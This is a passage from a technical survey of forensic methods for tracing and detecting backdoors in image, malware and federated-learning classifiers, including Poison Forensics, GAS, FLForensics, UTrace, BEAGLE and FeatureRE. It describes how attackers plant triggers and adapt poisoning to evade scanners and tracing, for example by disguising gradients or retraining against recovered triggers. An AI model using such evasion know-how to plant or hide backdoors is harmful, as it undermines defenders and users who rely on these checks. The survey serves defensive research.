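| Yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% / 98.9% | 98.7% / 96.6% | 11 |
| Yellow square | ImageNet | 99.1% / 99.1% | 91.1% / 97.2% | 143 |
| Trojan Attack | Faces (VGGFace) | 99.8% / 99.9% | 94.8% / 97.4% | 209 |
| Real eyeglasses | Faces (Wenger) | 99.5% / 97.1% | 0% / 0% | 2 |
| Altered program features | Malware (Ember) | 99.2% / 98.2% | 0% / 0% | 58 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% / 96.8% | – | 19 |
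| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% / 97.4% | – | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% / 96.8% | – | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% / 97.9% | – | 194 |

Using a recovered trigger to trace the poisoned data worked well for digital patches. It failed completely for the eyeglasses and malware attacks, because Neural Cleanse found no trigger in either case.

In the attacks in the last four rows, slight changes to correctly labelled training images make the network misclassify one particular image. That image carries no trigger, so these attacks are not backdoors in the sense used here. The poisoned images lie closer to the clean ones, and Poison Forensics needed an average of 10.7 rounds for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2 for the yellow square.

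If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the figures in the first row mean the method finds 4,945 of them and wrongly flags about 25 clean ones. The poisoned images it misses may not matter much. When Shan and colleagues removed only the missed eyeglass photographs and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

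### Attackers who expect an investigation

Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the tracing method. In one test, the attacker altered the poisoned face images so that their gradients resembled those of clean images. Precision was still 95.9% at the strongest setting that left a working backdoor, but the attack success rate had fallen from 99.5% to 28.3%. An image's gradients reflect its effect on the weights, so the attacker cannot make a poisoned image's gradients resemble a clean one's without weakening the backdoor.

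In another test, the attacker added 10,000 harmless images whose gradients filled the gap between clean and poisoned data. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, and the attack success rate fell to 21%. Shan and colleagues put the largest loss from any countermeasure at under 4%, but precision fell by 5.7 percentage points here. They also tried a label-specific backdoor designed to make poisoned and clean images indistinguishable by their neuron activations. It reduced precision and recall by less than 4%.

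Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection in *UTrace*. They point out that fine-tuning a network to give an uninformative answer on some examples is quite different from training it without those examples, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

The method also has to recognise when nobody has poisoned the data. Adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes depend on fine details of what the network has learned, so removing either group of training data in the first round should disturb them. If neither group can be discarded, the investigation stops. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 100 adversarial examples for each combination of four attacks and five datasets, and on 100 ordinary mistakes per dataset. It attributed none of them to poisoning.

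Shan and colleagues did not test the method against a "false flag" attack, in which an attacker tries to craft a misclassification that leads the method to blame an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Accusing a supplier also requires tamper-resistant records of where each example came from, which they consider an open problem.

### Scoring each example after all

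Influence functions are not the only way to score single examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found a fault that many such scores share. A typical one, TracIn, follows the network through training. Each training example z pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its own loss. If the same push also reduces the loss for the attack photograph a with the label "lock", then z has contributed to the mistake. With g for the gradient of an example's loss, the score is

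TracIn(z, a) = Σ over saved checkpoints: c · (g_z · g_a)

where c depends on the size of the training steps. The product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, and an example that the network already classifies confidently has a very short gradient. A stickered photograph becomes such an example once the network has learned the sticker. It then gets a low score, although it is part of the cause.

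The correction divides out the lengths and leaves only the direction:

GAS(z, a) = Σ over saved checkpoints: c · (g_z · g_a) / (|g_z| |g_a|)

Suppose the attack photograph has the gradient (3, 4), a stickered training photograph has (0.03, 0.04), and a difficult clean one has (4, −2). The dot products with the attack gradient are 0.25 for the stickered photograph and 4 for the clean one, so the clean photograph appears 16 times as influential. After the correction, the stickered photograph scores 1 and the clean one 0.18.

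Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the fault by adding 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, putting the zeros in the same class as the aeroplanes. They then looked for the training images responsible for how the model classified a new zero. The existing scores consistently failed to rank the training zeros highly. Correcting the scores increased the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25. On actual attacks, they report that GAS often found every malicious example without flagging a clean one.

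They also used the scores to find attack inputs among a set of suspicious ones. The "target" in their title refers to such an attack input. An attack input has an unusually large number of strong influences, whereas an ordinary input has mostly weak ones. An owner can therefore start with a batch of suspicious inputs, without first confirming an attack.

### When the culprit is a participant

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without sharing their data. The server sends out the current model, each participant trains it further on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server combines the changes. An investigator on the server cannot examine the training examples, so the aim is to identify the participant responsible for the backdoor.

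FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, uses models and updates that the server saved during some of the training rounds. It scores participant i much as TracIn scores an example, but with the participant's whole update in place of a single gradient:

s_i = − Σ over saved rounds: α · (gradient of the loss on the attack input · update from i)

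Here α is the learning rate. A high score means that the participant's updates pushed the model towards "lock" on the attack photograph. This score alone would also incriminate an honest participant with many photographs of lock signs, whose updates push the model towards "lock" on almost any input. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′_i, from an input without the trigger, which can be random noise labelled "lock". The honest participant scores high on both, while the attacker scores high only on the first.

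The method groups participants with similar pairs of scores, drops the groups whose average s is not positive, and flags any remaining group whose ratio s′/s is below the ratio for all remaining groups combined. Suppose the attackers average s = 8 and s′ = 1, and an equally large group of lock-sign owners averages s = 6 and s′ = 9. The overall ratio is 10/14, or 0.71. The method flags the attackers, whose ratio is 0.13, but not the owners, whose ratio is 1.5.

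This rule always flags at least one group if any remain, because the overall ratio is a weighted average, so at least one group must be at or below it. The investigator therefore needs separate evidence that the misclassification was an attack, and the paper describes how to adapt FLForensics to check this.

The paper also reports that Poison Forensics and GAS perform worse on unbalanced data, even when one owner holds the whole training set. This substantially qualifies the results in the table, since CIFAR-10, for example, has the same number of images in every class, and data collected in practice often does not.

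Rose and colleagues study a stricter arrangement, in which several servers train the model on data that none of them can read (secure multi-party computation). Hospitals might use it to train a joint model on patient records. An earlier method, Camel, removes one owner's data at a time and checks whether the mistake disappears. This works for a single malicious owner, but if two owners contributed the same poison, removing either one's data leaves the other's copy in place, and both look innocent. Rose and colleagues show that this happens even if the removal is exact.

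Their method, UTrace, compares gradients instead, so a second copy of the poison does not hide the first. It scores each owner on only their most relevant examples. If 10 of an owner's 1,000 examples are poisoned and score 0.9 while the others score 0, the average over all 1,000 is 0.009, but the average of the top ten is 0.9. The investigator sees only the owners' scores, because scores for individual examples could reveal whose records are in the data. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on images, text and malware, and report that it remains effective when little of the data is poisoned and when the poison is split among several owners.

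### Securing the model itself

These tracing methods all depend on records from before the attack. Poison Forensics needs the complete training set, GAS also needs saved copies of the weights, and FLForensics needs the participants' updates. A buyer who downloaded a finished network usually has none of these.

Sometimes the investigator does not have the right model. A car's network may continue to learn on the road, so the manufacturer's copy may no longer match the one that misread the sign. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes how to recover the running network from a copy of the device's memory. The program, AiP, first finds the Python object that describes the network and reads the name and shape of each layer. The weights are often in the graphics processor's memory, stored as long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where a layer begins. AiP uses the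 names, shapes and memory addresses found in main memory to locate each layer's weights, then rebuilds the network on the investigator's machine.

It recovered all 30 networks in the main test with their original accuracy, taking between about one minute and six hours for each. In a separate experiment, Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned traffic-sign networks while they were still learning. Neural Cleanse, applied to the recovered networks, flagged the right class in all 24 poisoned networks listed, but also flagged a wrong class in four. A test that used only the network's answers to submitted images flagged none and took about two days per network, compared with an hour and a half for Neural Cleanse.

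In nine of the 24 networks, the planted trigger worked on fewer than 13% of images. The flag is evidence that someone tampered with those networks, but it would not establish that a sticker caused a particular crash.

AiP needs a complete copy of the memory. Secure hardware can prevent this copying, and a heavily disguised software framework would hinder AiP. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues write that such recovery methods omit the program code needed to run a model again. Their newer system also recovers this code. In *NeuroScope* (2025), Wu, Zou and colleagues reconstruct a network from the compiled program on a device.

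A recovered model does not include its training data. An investigator can search the model for a trigger, but can trace the poisoned examples only if the device's operator kept the training data.

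## 2023: learning from captured attack inputs

An investigator who has a network but not its training data may still have some attack inputs, such as photographs of speed-limit signs that a car classified as "lock". BEAGLE, a method Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, uses these inputs to work out what kind of trigger the attacker planted. It then adjusts existing scanners to search for that kind of trigger in other networks.

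### How scanners fare with unfamiliar triggers

To show why scanners need this help, Cheng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and ABS on five kinds of trigger. Two were coloured polygons, one universal and one label-specific, and two were the photo filters Nashville and Toaster. The fifth was WaNet, which warps the image so slightly that people can hardly see it. Each test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks, and the table gives the share each scanner judged correctly.

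| Scanner | Universal polygon | Label-specific polygon | Nashville | Toaster | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, patch setting | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, filter setting | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Triggers recovered by BEAGLE, applied directly | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Scanners adjusted by BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

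Guessing would score 0.50, and a single network changes a score by 0.025, so only large differences mean much. Neural Cleanse did well on universal polygons and poorly on everything else. On a WaNet network, the smallest mask it found for the target was so large that it looked like an ordinary feature of the target class, so Neural Cleanse classified the network as clean.

In its filter setting, ABS searches for a linear change to the pixel values. This suits Nashville, which changes the values in one colour channel, but it does not suit Toaster. On the WaNet network, the filter ABS recovered converted only 20% of the images.

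Cheng and colleagues attribute these failures to how the search works. The optimiser starts from a clean image and follows the gradient of the loss towards images that the network assigns to the target class. Ordinary images of that class fill a large region, while images with the planted trigger may fill a small, isolated one, so the gradient usually leads to the ordinary images. The search needs extra information to reach the small region.

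The fourth row shows that recovering a trigger from one network and trying it on the next isn't enough. Even with the most favourable cut-off, this worked only moderately for filters and hardly at all for polygons. This is probably because a Nashville filter is much the same in every attack, while each attacker can draw a different polygon.

The scanners in the last row had an advantage because BEAGLE had already analysed attack inputs from three other backdoored networks for each kind of trigger. Neural Cleanse and ABS had no such evidence. The table therefore shows how much this evidence helps, but it does not show that, without it, BEAGLE would search better than Neural Cleanse or ABS.

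### Splitting an attack input in two

The investigator needs the 10 attack inputs, the 100 or so clean images, the victim and target labels, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce realistic images of a certain kind.

If the trigger is a patch, each pixel of the attack input follows the formula for blending, which the investigator can solve for the original image:

x ⊕ t = x · (1 − m) + t · m

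x = ((x ⊕ t) − t · m) / (1 − m)

Cheng and colleagues call the first operation stamping and the second unstamping. Suppose a pixel of the sign has brightness 200, the trigger has brightness 50 there, and m is 0.3. Stamping gives 140 + 15 = 155, and unstamping gives (155 − 15) / 0.7 = 200. If the original image is known, solving the same equation for t recovers the trigger.

The investigator knows only the 155, however, and has to find x, t and m. Countless combinations fit, including one in which the whole photograph is the trigger. Under a solid sticker, where m is 1, the second formula divides by zero, because nothing of the sign is left in those pixels. BEAGLE therefore improves its estimates of the clean image and the trigger in turn, with the GAN filling in what the formula cannot supply:

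1. Start with a random trigger and unstamp it from the attack input. The result, x̂, is a rough and noisy picture.
2. Use the GAN to produce a realistic image x̃ that resembles x̂.
3. Unstamp x̃ from the attack input, which leaves a better estimate of the trigger, t̃.
4. Stamp t̃ on x̃ and compare the result with the attack input.
5. Stamp t̃ on the clean images.
6. Check that the network gives the target for the images from steps 4 and 5.
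7. Check that the network gives the victim label for x̃ alone.

The procedure then repeats with the new estimates. An optimiser adjusts x̃ and t̃ to reduce a single total:

L(M(x̃ ⊕ t̃), y_t) + L(M(x_v ⊕ t̃), y_t) + L(M(x̃), y_v) + α · [LPIPS(x̂, x̃) + ‖(x ⊕ t) − (x̃ ⊕ t̃)‖]

Here x_v is a clean image, y_t is the target label and y_v is the victim label. The three L terms correspond to steps 6 and 7. In the sign example, they require that the network classify the reconstructed sign as a speed limit, and that it classify both this sign and other signs as "lock" when the recovered sticker is added. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing features that a trained network extracts from them. The last term is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the attack input and its reconstruction.

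The number α, normally 100, sets the balance between a faithful picture and a working trigger. For an attack that blends in a reflection of another scene, the recovered trigger converted 98% of images with α at 100 but only 82% with α at 100,000, because the optimisation then gave too much weight to a faithful picture.

In early rounds, the estimate of m is poor, so unstamping removes too much and leaves a dark image. BEAGLE corrects this by giving the unstamped image the same average brightness and spread of values as the clean images. For one almost invisible trigger, this step raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the recovered trigger from 74% to 92%.

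### Triggers that change every pixel

A filter or a warp has no sticker to remove. Cheng and colleagues assume that people still recognise the altered picture, and that each new pixel therefore depends mainly on the old pixels around it. They calculate it as a weighted sum over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood:

new pixel = Σ (weight · old pixel) + bias

In their example, a pixel with the value 3 has the neighbours 5, 1, 8, 2, 16, 4, 0 and 7. With a bias of 0, its new value is

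5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.0 + 4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.2 = 7.8

Each pixel has its own nine weights and a bias for each colour. This lets BEAGLE imitate a warp, which shifts different parts of the picture in different directions. For the Nashville filter, the nine weights are the same at every pixel, and eight of them are zero.

Because of this flexibility, even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 27,648 weights and 3,072 biases. To limit the possibilities, BEAGLE penalises large differences between neighbouring grids. It calculates the penalty by averaging the grids over small areas and comparing each grid with the average.

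These transformations have no simple inverse, so BEAGLE uses the GAN to undo them. It adjusts the brightness and spread of the attack input, and the GAN reconstructs a clean image from the result.

The investigator does not know in advance whether the trigger is a patch or a transformation, so BEAGLE runs a few steps with each of four trigger forms and continues with the form whose trigger converts the most clean images to the target class.

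| Form that BEAGLE tried | Planted: small patch | Planted: reflection | Planted: photo filter | Planted: WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 99% | 76% | 52% | 84% |
| Even blend | 87% | 96% | 85% | 78% |
| Simple transformation | 42% | 71% | 98% | 74% |
| Complex transformation | 82% | 74% | 68% | 97% |

The right form scored highest each time, by at least 12 percentage points, but some of the wrong forms also scored well. A solid patch converted 84% of images in the WaNet network, although the attacker had used no patch. An investigator who had tried only patches could have mistaken that result for a successful recovery.

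### From triggers to a scanner

BEAGLE next turns each recovered trigger into a list of numbers. For a solid patch, these are the position of its centre, its size and its pixel values. For an even blend, they are only the pixel values, and for a transformation, they are the weights and biases. A standard clustering algorithm groups similar lists, and BEAGLE describes each number within a group by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

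In one test, the clustering divided 35 networks with seven kinds of attack into 11 groups. Five kinds formed one group each, while the reflection and stripe attacks formed three groups each because they had used three different images. On random samples of 50 TrojAI networks, BEAGLE identified the type of trigger almost perfectly.

The last stage adds a penalty to the loss of an existing scanner for every feature f that falls outside the usual range:

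penalty = 0 if f is between μ − zσ and μ + zσ, otherwise δ · |f − μ|

With z = 1.04, the range runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile. Cheng and colleagues calculate this range for polygons in 20 TrojAI networks, where the recovered sizes had a mean of 1,316.83 pixels and a standard deviation of 283.58. They give the permitted range as 1,033.25 to 1,600.41, which is exactly one standard deviation on each side of the mean. Using 1.04 would give 1,021.91 to 1,611.75. The difference of 11 pixels at each end hardly matters here, but the mismatch between the formula and the example is relevant to anyone reproducing the method.

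The penalty outside the range is so large that it nearly confines the optimiser to patterns of the usual size. With δ at 100, a pattern of 1,600 pixels incurs no penalty, while one of 1,601 pixels adds 28,417 to the loss. By comparison, the cross-entropy for an image is only 4.6 when the network gives the target a probability of 1%.

Neural Cleanse, by contrast, always penalizes larger masks, so it can find a tiny natural shortcut instead of the planted polygon. The adjusted scanner avoids such shortcuts but may miss an unusually large or small polygon, since almost a third of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation from the mean.

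The width of the range determines which mistakes are more common. On 100 backdoored and 100 clean networks, a range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile led to 5 missed backdoors and 10 false alarms. The normal range led to 9 missed backdoors and 4 false alarms.

### Results on the TrojAI networks

Cheng and colleagues used 2,532 networks, 2,112 of them from rounds 2 and 3 of TrojAI. They added the learned penalties to five scanners, including Trinity, another entry in the competition. They used only Trinity's trigger search. For each setting, BEAGLE learned from 20 backdoored networks. The hand-tuned versions of K-Arm and ABS use details that the organisers had published, such as every polygon having a single colour.

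| Scanner | Triggers | Round 2: original / hand-tuned / with BEAGLE | Round 3: original / hand-tuned / with BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Universal polygons | 85.7% / – / 94.3% | 84.8% / – / 94.9% |
| TABOR | Universal polygons | 82.6% / – / 94.1% | 82.8% / – / 92.7% |
| K-Arm | Polygons | 77.3% / 86.1% / 87.4% | 84.9% / 91.8% / 92.1% |
| ABS | Polygons | 68.7% / 90.5% / 91.4% | 74.6% / 91.0% / 92.6% |
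| ABS | Filters | 85.1% / – / 91.2% | 81.1% / – / 90.1% |
| ABS | All | 71.9% / – / 88.3% | 71.2% / – / 87.6% |
| Trinity | All | 50.7% / – / 64.4% | 50.4% / – / 65.1% |

The accuracies in the first two rows can mislead. In the round 2 test with universal polygons, only 92 of the 644 networks had a backdoor, so a scanner that called every network clean would have scored 85.7%, the same as Neural Cleanse. The counts are more informative: Neural Cleanse found 85 of the 92 backdoors and raised 85 false alarms, while with BEAGLE's penalties it found 76 and raised 21 false alarms. Missing nine more backdoors to avoid 64 false alarms is a good trade-off for a buyer who has many networks to check, but less so for one who must not miss a backdoor.

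The rows for all triggers are easier to interpret because half of those networks had a backdoor. In round 2, the penalties raised the number of backdoors ABS found from 276 to 467 out of 552, while false alarms rose from 34 to 44. In round 3, the number found rose from 331 to 409 out of 503, and false alarms fell from 118 to 31.

The 552 networks are all the backdoored ones in round 2, so this test seems to include the 20 that BEAGLE had learned from. Those 20 could not account for all 191 extra detections, but they may have improved the score slightly.

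The gain over the hand-tuned scanners was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. This is arguably the most useful result in the table, because BEAGLE learned automatically from a sample of attacks about as much as the developers had built in by hand after the organisers told them what to expect.

### Results on less visible triggers

Cheng and colleagues also trained their own networks with more complex attacks and scanned them with ABS. BEAGLE learned from five other networks for each attack. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for 30 backdoored and 30 clean networks per attack. Its last two columns show how many images, on average, the best trigger found in a clean network converted.

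| Attack | What the trigger does | ABS accuracy | ABS with BEAGLE | Clean networks, ABS | Clean networks, with BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Adds a patch that varies from image to image | 0.83 | 1.00 | 55% | 19% |
| Reflection | Blends in another scene | 0.65 | 0.93 | 56% | 72% |
| SIG | Adds stripes | 0.50 | 0.90 | 55% | 40% |
| Blend | Adds a faint random pattern | 0.85 | 0.93 | 29% | 54% |
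| Invisible | Hides a pattern in the whole image | 0.52 | 0.95 | 18% | 74% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 0.58 | 0.93 | 20% | 80% |
| DFST | Changes the visual style | 0.58 | 0.92 | 30% | 79% |

Accuracy was 0.90 or higher for every attack, as it was for four attacks on traffic signs and two on ImageNet. The adjusted scanner also scored higher than ordinary ABS on two newer attacks. It scored 0.98, compared with 0.60, on LIRA, which trains a second network to hide the trigger, and 0.88, compared with 0.63, on an attack whose trigger is a second object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of a truck.

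The last column shows a weakness, however. ABS calls a network backdoored if the recovered trigger converts at least 88% of the images. With BEAGLE's warp model, the search found transformations that converted an average of 80% of images in networks without a backdoor. The standard deviation was 7 points, so the cut-off was only a little over one standard deviation above this average. Only one of the 30 clean networks crossed it, but a slightly lower cut-off could have caused many false alarms.

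Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of the transformation, which can produce something close to an adversarial example. They point out that the backdoored networks were still distinguishable, with an average of 94%. But without clean networks for comparison, an investigator who found a transformation that works on 80% of images would have little evidence of an attack.

### How faithful the recovered images are

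Cheng and colleagues judged the quality of the split itself by comparing BEAGLE with *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019), an earlier method that also removes triggers from individual images. Februus was designed to protect a network in use, such as one in a car that has to respond to a sign immediately. It cleans every incoming image, whether or not the image has a trigger.

It first makes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the network's answer, with a technique called GradCAM. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps a_i, each showing where in the image a certain feature occurs. GradCAM calculates how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on each map, averages this over all positions to obtain a weight α_i, and combines the maps:

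heat map = max(0, Σ α_i · a_i)

If a sticker caused the network's answer, it should be the part of the image that influenced the answer most. Februus removes every region whose influence exceeds a set threshold, and a GAN fills the hole to match its surroundings. The network then classifies the repaired image. If the hole were left unfilled, accuracy could fall by as much as 10%.

Doan and colleagues tested Februus with flowers, sticky notes, flag badges and a face tattoo as triggers. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25% on four datasets, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. It was less effective against a label-specific backdoor, reducing the success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. They could have reduced it further, but accuracy would have fallen.

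Cheng and colleagues ran both methods on 30 combinations of attack, dataset and network. On average, the triggers that BEAGLE recovered converted 96% of test images, compared with 45% for Februus. The networks correctly classified all of the images that BEAGLE cleaned, but only 38% of those that Februus cleaned.

Those averages exaggerate the difference between the methods for the triggers Februus was meant to handle. Doan and colleagues designed it for visible objects, but most of the 30 combinations used reflections, filters, warps and other triggers that have no small region to cut out. With a small corner patch, the networks correctly classified 80% to 100% of the images Februus had cleaned, depending on the dataset, and the cut-out patches converted 63% to 100% of test images.

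BEAGLE's perfect score for cleaned images is also less impressive than it sounds, because the optimiser had adjusted those images until the same network gave the victim label. Comparing the images with the original photographs is a better test. On structural similarity, where identical images score 1, BEAGLE's cleaned images averaged 0.82 and those from Februus 0.69, but the attack inputs scored 0.78 before any cleaning. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, BEAGLE's cleaning slightly reduced the similarity to the originals, from 0.97 to 0.95.

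The recovered triggers are more convincing, since the 96% was measured on images that the optimiser had not used. Cheng and colleagues also planted the same trigger in two networks with different architectures, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. The triggers recovered from one network worked on the other for almost all of the ten attacks. They are therefore unlikely to depend only on a peculiarity of a single network, which suggests that they would be suitable for unlearning.

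### What the method needs from an incident

BEAGLE needs only ten attack inputs and 100 clean images for each network, but learning the range of polygon sizes from 20 networks took 200 attack inputs and up to 2,000 clean images. In their presentation, Cheng and colleagues list "a set of trojaned models" among the things the investigator has. A company that has been attacked once has only one such network, so BEAGLE can recover its trigger but cannot learn how much triggers of that kind vary.

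The attack inputs turned out to be less important than the clean images. With only 2 attack inputs instead of 10, the recovered WaNet trigger still converted 94% of images. Reducing the clean images had a much greater effect:

| Clean images | ASR of recovered WaNet trigger | ASR of recovered patch | Similarity of recovered patch to the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 0.94 |
| 50 | 78% | 100% | 0.86 |
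| 20 | 50% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 28% | 100% | 0.60 |

Cheng and colleagues call the effect of the number of images minor, but the WaNet column contradicts this. With some 30,000 adjustable numbers and only 10 images, the optimiser can probably find a transformation that suits those images and few others. The patch always worked, but looked less and less like the original. *UNICORN* (2023) describes a search for several kinds of trigger, using 10 clean images per class and no attack inputs. For CIFAR-10, that is 100 clean images, the same number that BEAGLE uses.

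The GAN's training data need not closely match the network's. Cheng and colleagues used a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 to analyse reflection attacks on traffic signs and faces. The similarity of the cleaned images fell from 0.81 on CIFAR-10 to 0.58 for signs and 0.42 for faces, but the recovered triggers still converted at least 96% of images. Such a GAN is good enough for building a scanner, but not for showing what the original photograph looked like. They tested a mismatched GAN only on reflections, not on filters and warps, where the GAN also does the unstamping.

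Someone also has to recognise the attack inputs and know the victim class. People may not notice an attack that turns one class into another that looks almost the same, and Cheng and colleagues leave this case out. A few wrong inputs do little harm, since the recovered trigger still converted about 90% of images when half of the 10 inputs were ordinary mistakes.

Another test used 10 adversarial examples made for a clean network, which could lead an investigator to suspect a backdoor where there was none. The best trigger BEAGLE extracted from them converted 69.7% of the clean images, well below the rates for most planted triggers, and the resulting scanner flagged none of 10 clean networks.

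Several backdoors with the same target are harder to analyse. Cheng and colleagues mixed attack inputs with a patch, a filter and a warp, and BEAGLE summarised them as a single patch that worked on 91.7% of images. The scanner built from this patch correctly classified all 20 test networks. But the patch would have misled an investigator about the attack, because it describes neither the filter nor the warp. Reese and colleagues also list several triggers for one target as a situation where trigger inversion can perform poorly.

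An attacker who knows about BEAGLE can run it on their own network, stamp the recovered trigger on clean images and train the network to classify them correctly. Cheng and colleagues report that wherever this weakened BEAGLE, it also weakened the attack. For the striped trigger, the ASR of the recovered version fell from 94% to 21%, and that of the planted version from 95% to 57%. Their figures for DFST do not fit this conclusion, because the countermeasure gave the attacker a partial advantage. The ASR of the recovered trigger fell from 92% to 77%, while that of the planted trigger stayed at 99.6% and clean accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point.

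### Attacks that BEAGLE has not seen

Cheng and colleagues list the lack of transfer to new kinds of attack as a limitation. They tested it on 20 WaNet networks and 20 clean ones. A scanner that had learned from patches found none of the backdoors, for an accuracy of 0.50. One that had learned from filters found two and raised one false alarm, for an accuracy of 0.53.

The scanner that learned from WaNet found 18 of the 20 backdoored networks, with a reported accuracy of 0.93. The paper lists 1 clean network correctly identified and 19 false alarms for this scanner, which would make its accuracy 0.475. These two counts were almost certainly swapped, since 19 correct and 1 false alarm would give 0.925.

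Accuracy fell less when the new trigger was closer to the known ones. In TrojAI, the adjusted scanner's accuracy was 0.93 with examples of all five photo filters and 0.87 when one filter was missing from the examples. Knowledge of other filters evidently helped it detect the missing one, whereas knowledge of patches was no help in detecting a warp. The patch scanner reported all 40 networks as clean, so its owner would have had no sign that it was searching for the wrong kind of trigger.

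## 2022 to 2026: image triggers that are not small patches

A buyer who suspects a downloaded network usually has no attack inputs, so they cannot use BEAGLE to work out what kind of trigger to look for. Several research groups have instead widened the search so that one procedure covers patches, filters, warps and other whole-image changes. But an optimiser with enough freedom can turn any picture into one that the network assigns to the suspected target, so each method needs a limit that rules out such changes without ruling out the attacker's trigger.

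### Why a pixel mask cannot describe a warp

Suppose a warp moves part of a sign one pixel to the right. WaNet's warps are subtler, but whole pixels keep the arithmetic simple. Here are four neighbouring pixels from two photographs, each with an edge in the middle:

| | Before the warp | After the warp |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 40, 40, 200, 200 | 40, 40, 40, 200 |
| Photograph B | 200, 200, 40, 40 | 200, 200, 200, 40 |

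The third pixel gets darker in A and brighter in B. A search for a mask and a pattern has to produce both changes with the same m and t:

200 · (1 − m) + t · m = 40

40 · (1 − m) + t · m = 200

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 160 · (1 − m) = −160, so m would have to be 2. A mask value cannot exceed 1. The closest permitted solution is m = 1 and t = 120, which makes the pixel the same grey in both photographs and reproduces neither warp.

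Each photograph can instead be described by its left shade, its right shade and the position of the edge. A becomes (40, 200, 2), B becomes (200, 40, 2), and the warp changes the last number to 3 in both. A mask of (0, 0, 1) with a 3 in the last place of the pattern reproduces the warp exactly. Real photographs have many edges in different places and need a much richer description, but in the same way, a trigger that looks different in every picture can be constant in that description.

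### FeatureRE: values that triggered images share

In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for that constant inside the network. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The front part, A, turns an image x into a list of feature values, a = A(x), and the back part, B, turns those values into an answer.

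Because a universal trigger works on any picture, Wang and colleagues reasoned that some features must have nearly the same values in every triggered image, and that these values must produce the target whatever the other features are. Suppose one feature is close to 8 in every warped photograph and close to 0 in clean ones. If an investigator changes that feature to 8 in a clean photograph's list of features and passes the list to B, the network should output "lock". All the lists with an 8 in that position form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane.

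FeatureRE searches together for a mask m over the features and an image transformation F that produces the shared values. F is a UNet, a neural network that converts one image into another.

minimise over F and m: L(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), y_t), where t = mean(m · A(F(x)))

subject to ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁, std(m · A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂ and ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃

The first limit keeps the changed image close to the original. Its default of 0.15 allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The second limit requires the masked features to vary little across changed images, and the third restricts the mask to 5% of the features.

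The method flags a label if inserting the values t directly into the network converts more than 80% of clean images. This check does not use images changed by F, so a flag does not establish that F is a working trigger.

Wang and colleagues compared scanners on CIFAR-10, with 10 clean images per class. The table shows how many backdoored networks each scanner found out of 20. The "input-aware" attack uses a generator to draw a different trigger for every image.

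| Scanner | Patch | Nashville filter | WaNet | Input-aware | False alarms among 20 clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

FeatureRE also found 17 of 20 WaNet backdoors in digit and traffic-sign networks. It did less well on an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, where its accuracy was 85%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this attack mixes the trigger's features with normal ones.

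The separation between the two kinds of features is evidently common, but an attacker who accepts some loss of accuracy can also break it deliberately. When the researchers trained patch backdoors to do this, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The networks' accuracy on clean images fell from 94.3% to 87.4%, which the researchers take as support for their view that a network cannot mix the two kinds of features without working less well. But the backdoor still worked on 93.7% of images.

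### UNICORN: searching in a learned description

*UNICORN*, published in 2023 by members of the same group, comes closer to the example with the edges. It looks for a function φ that describes the image in other terms, applies a mask and a pattern there, and converts the result back into pixels:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

For a sticker, φ can leave the picture as it is, and the formula becomes the familiar one for a patch. For a warp, φ has to separate shapes from their positions. The investigator does not know φ in advance, so UNICORN trains two UNets, P in place of φ and Q in place of its inverse, while it searches for m and t:

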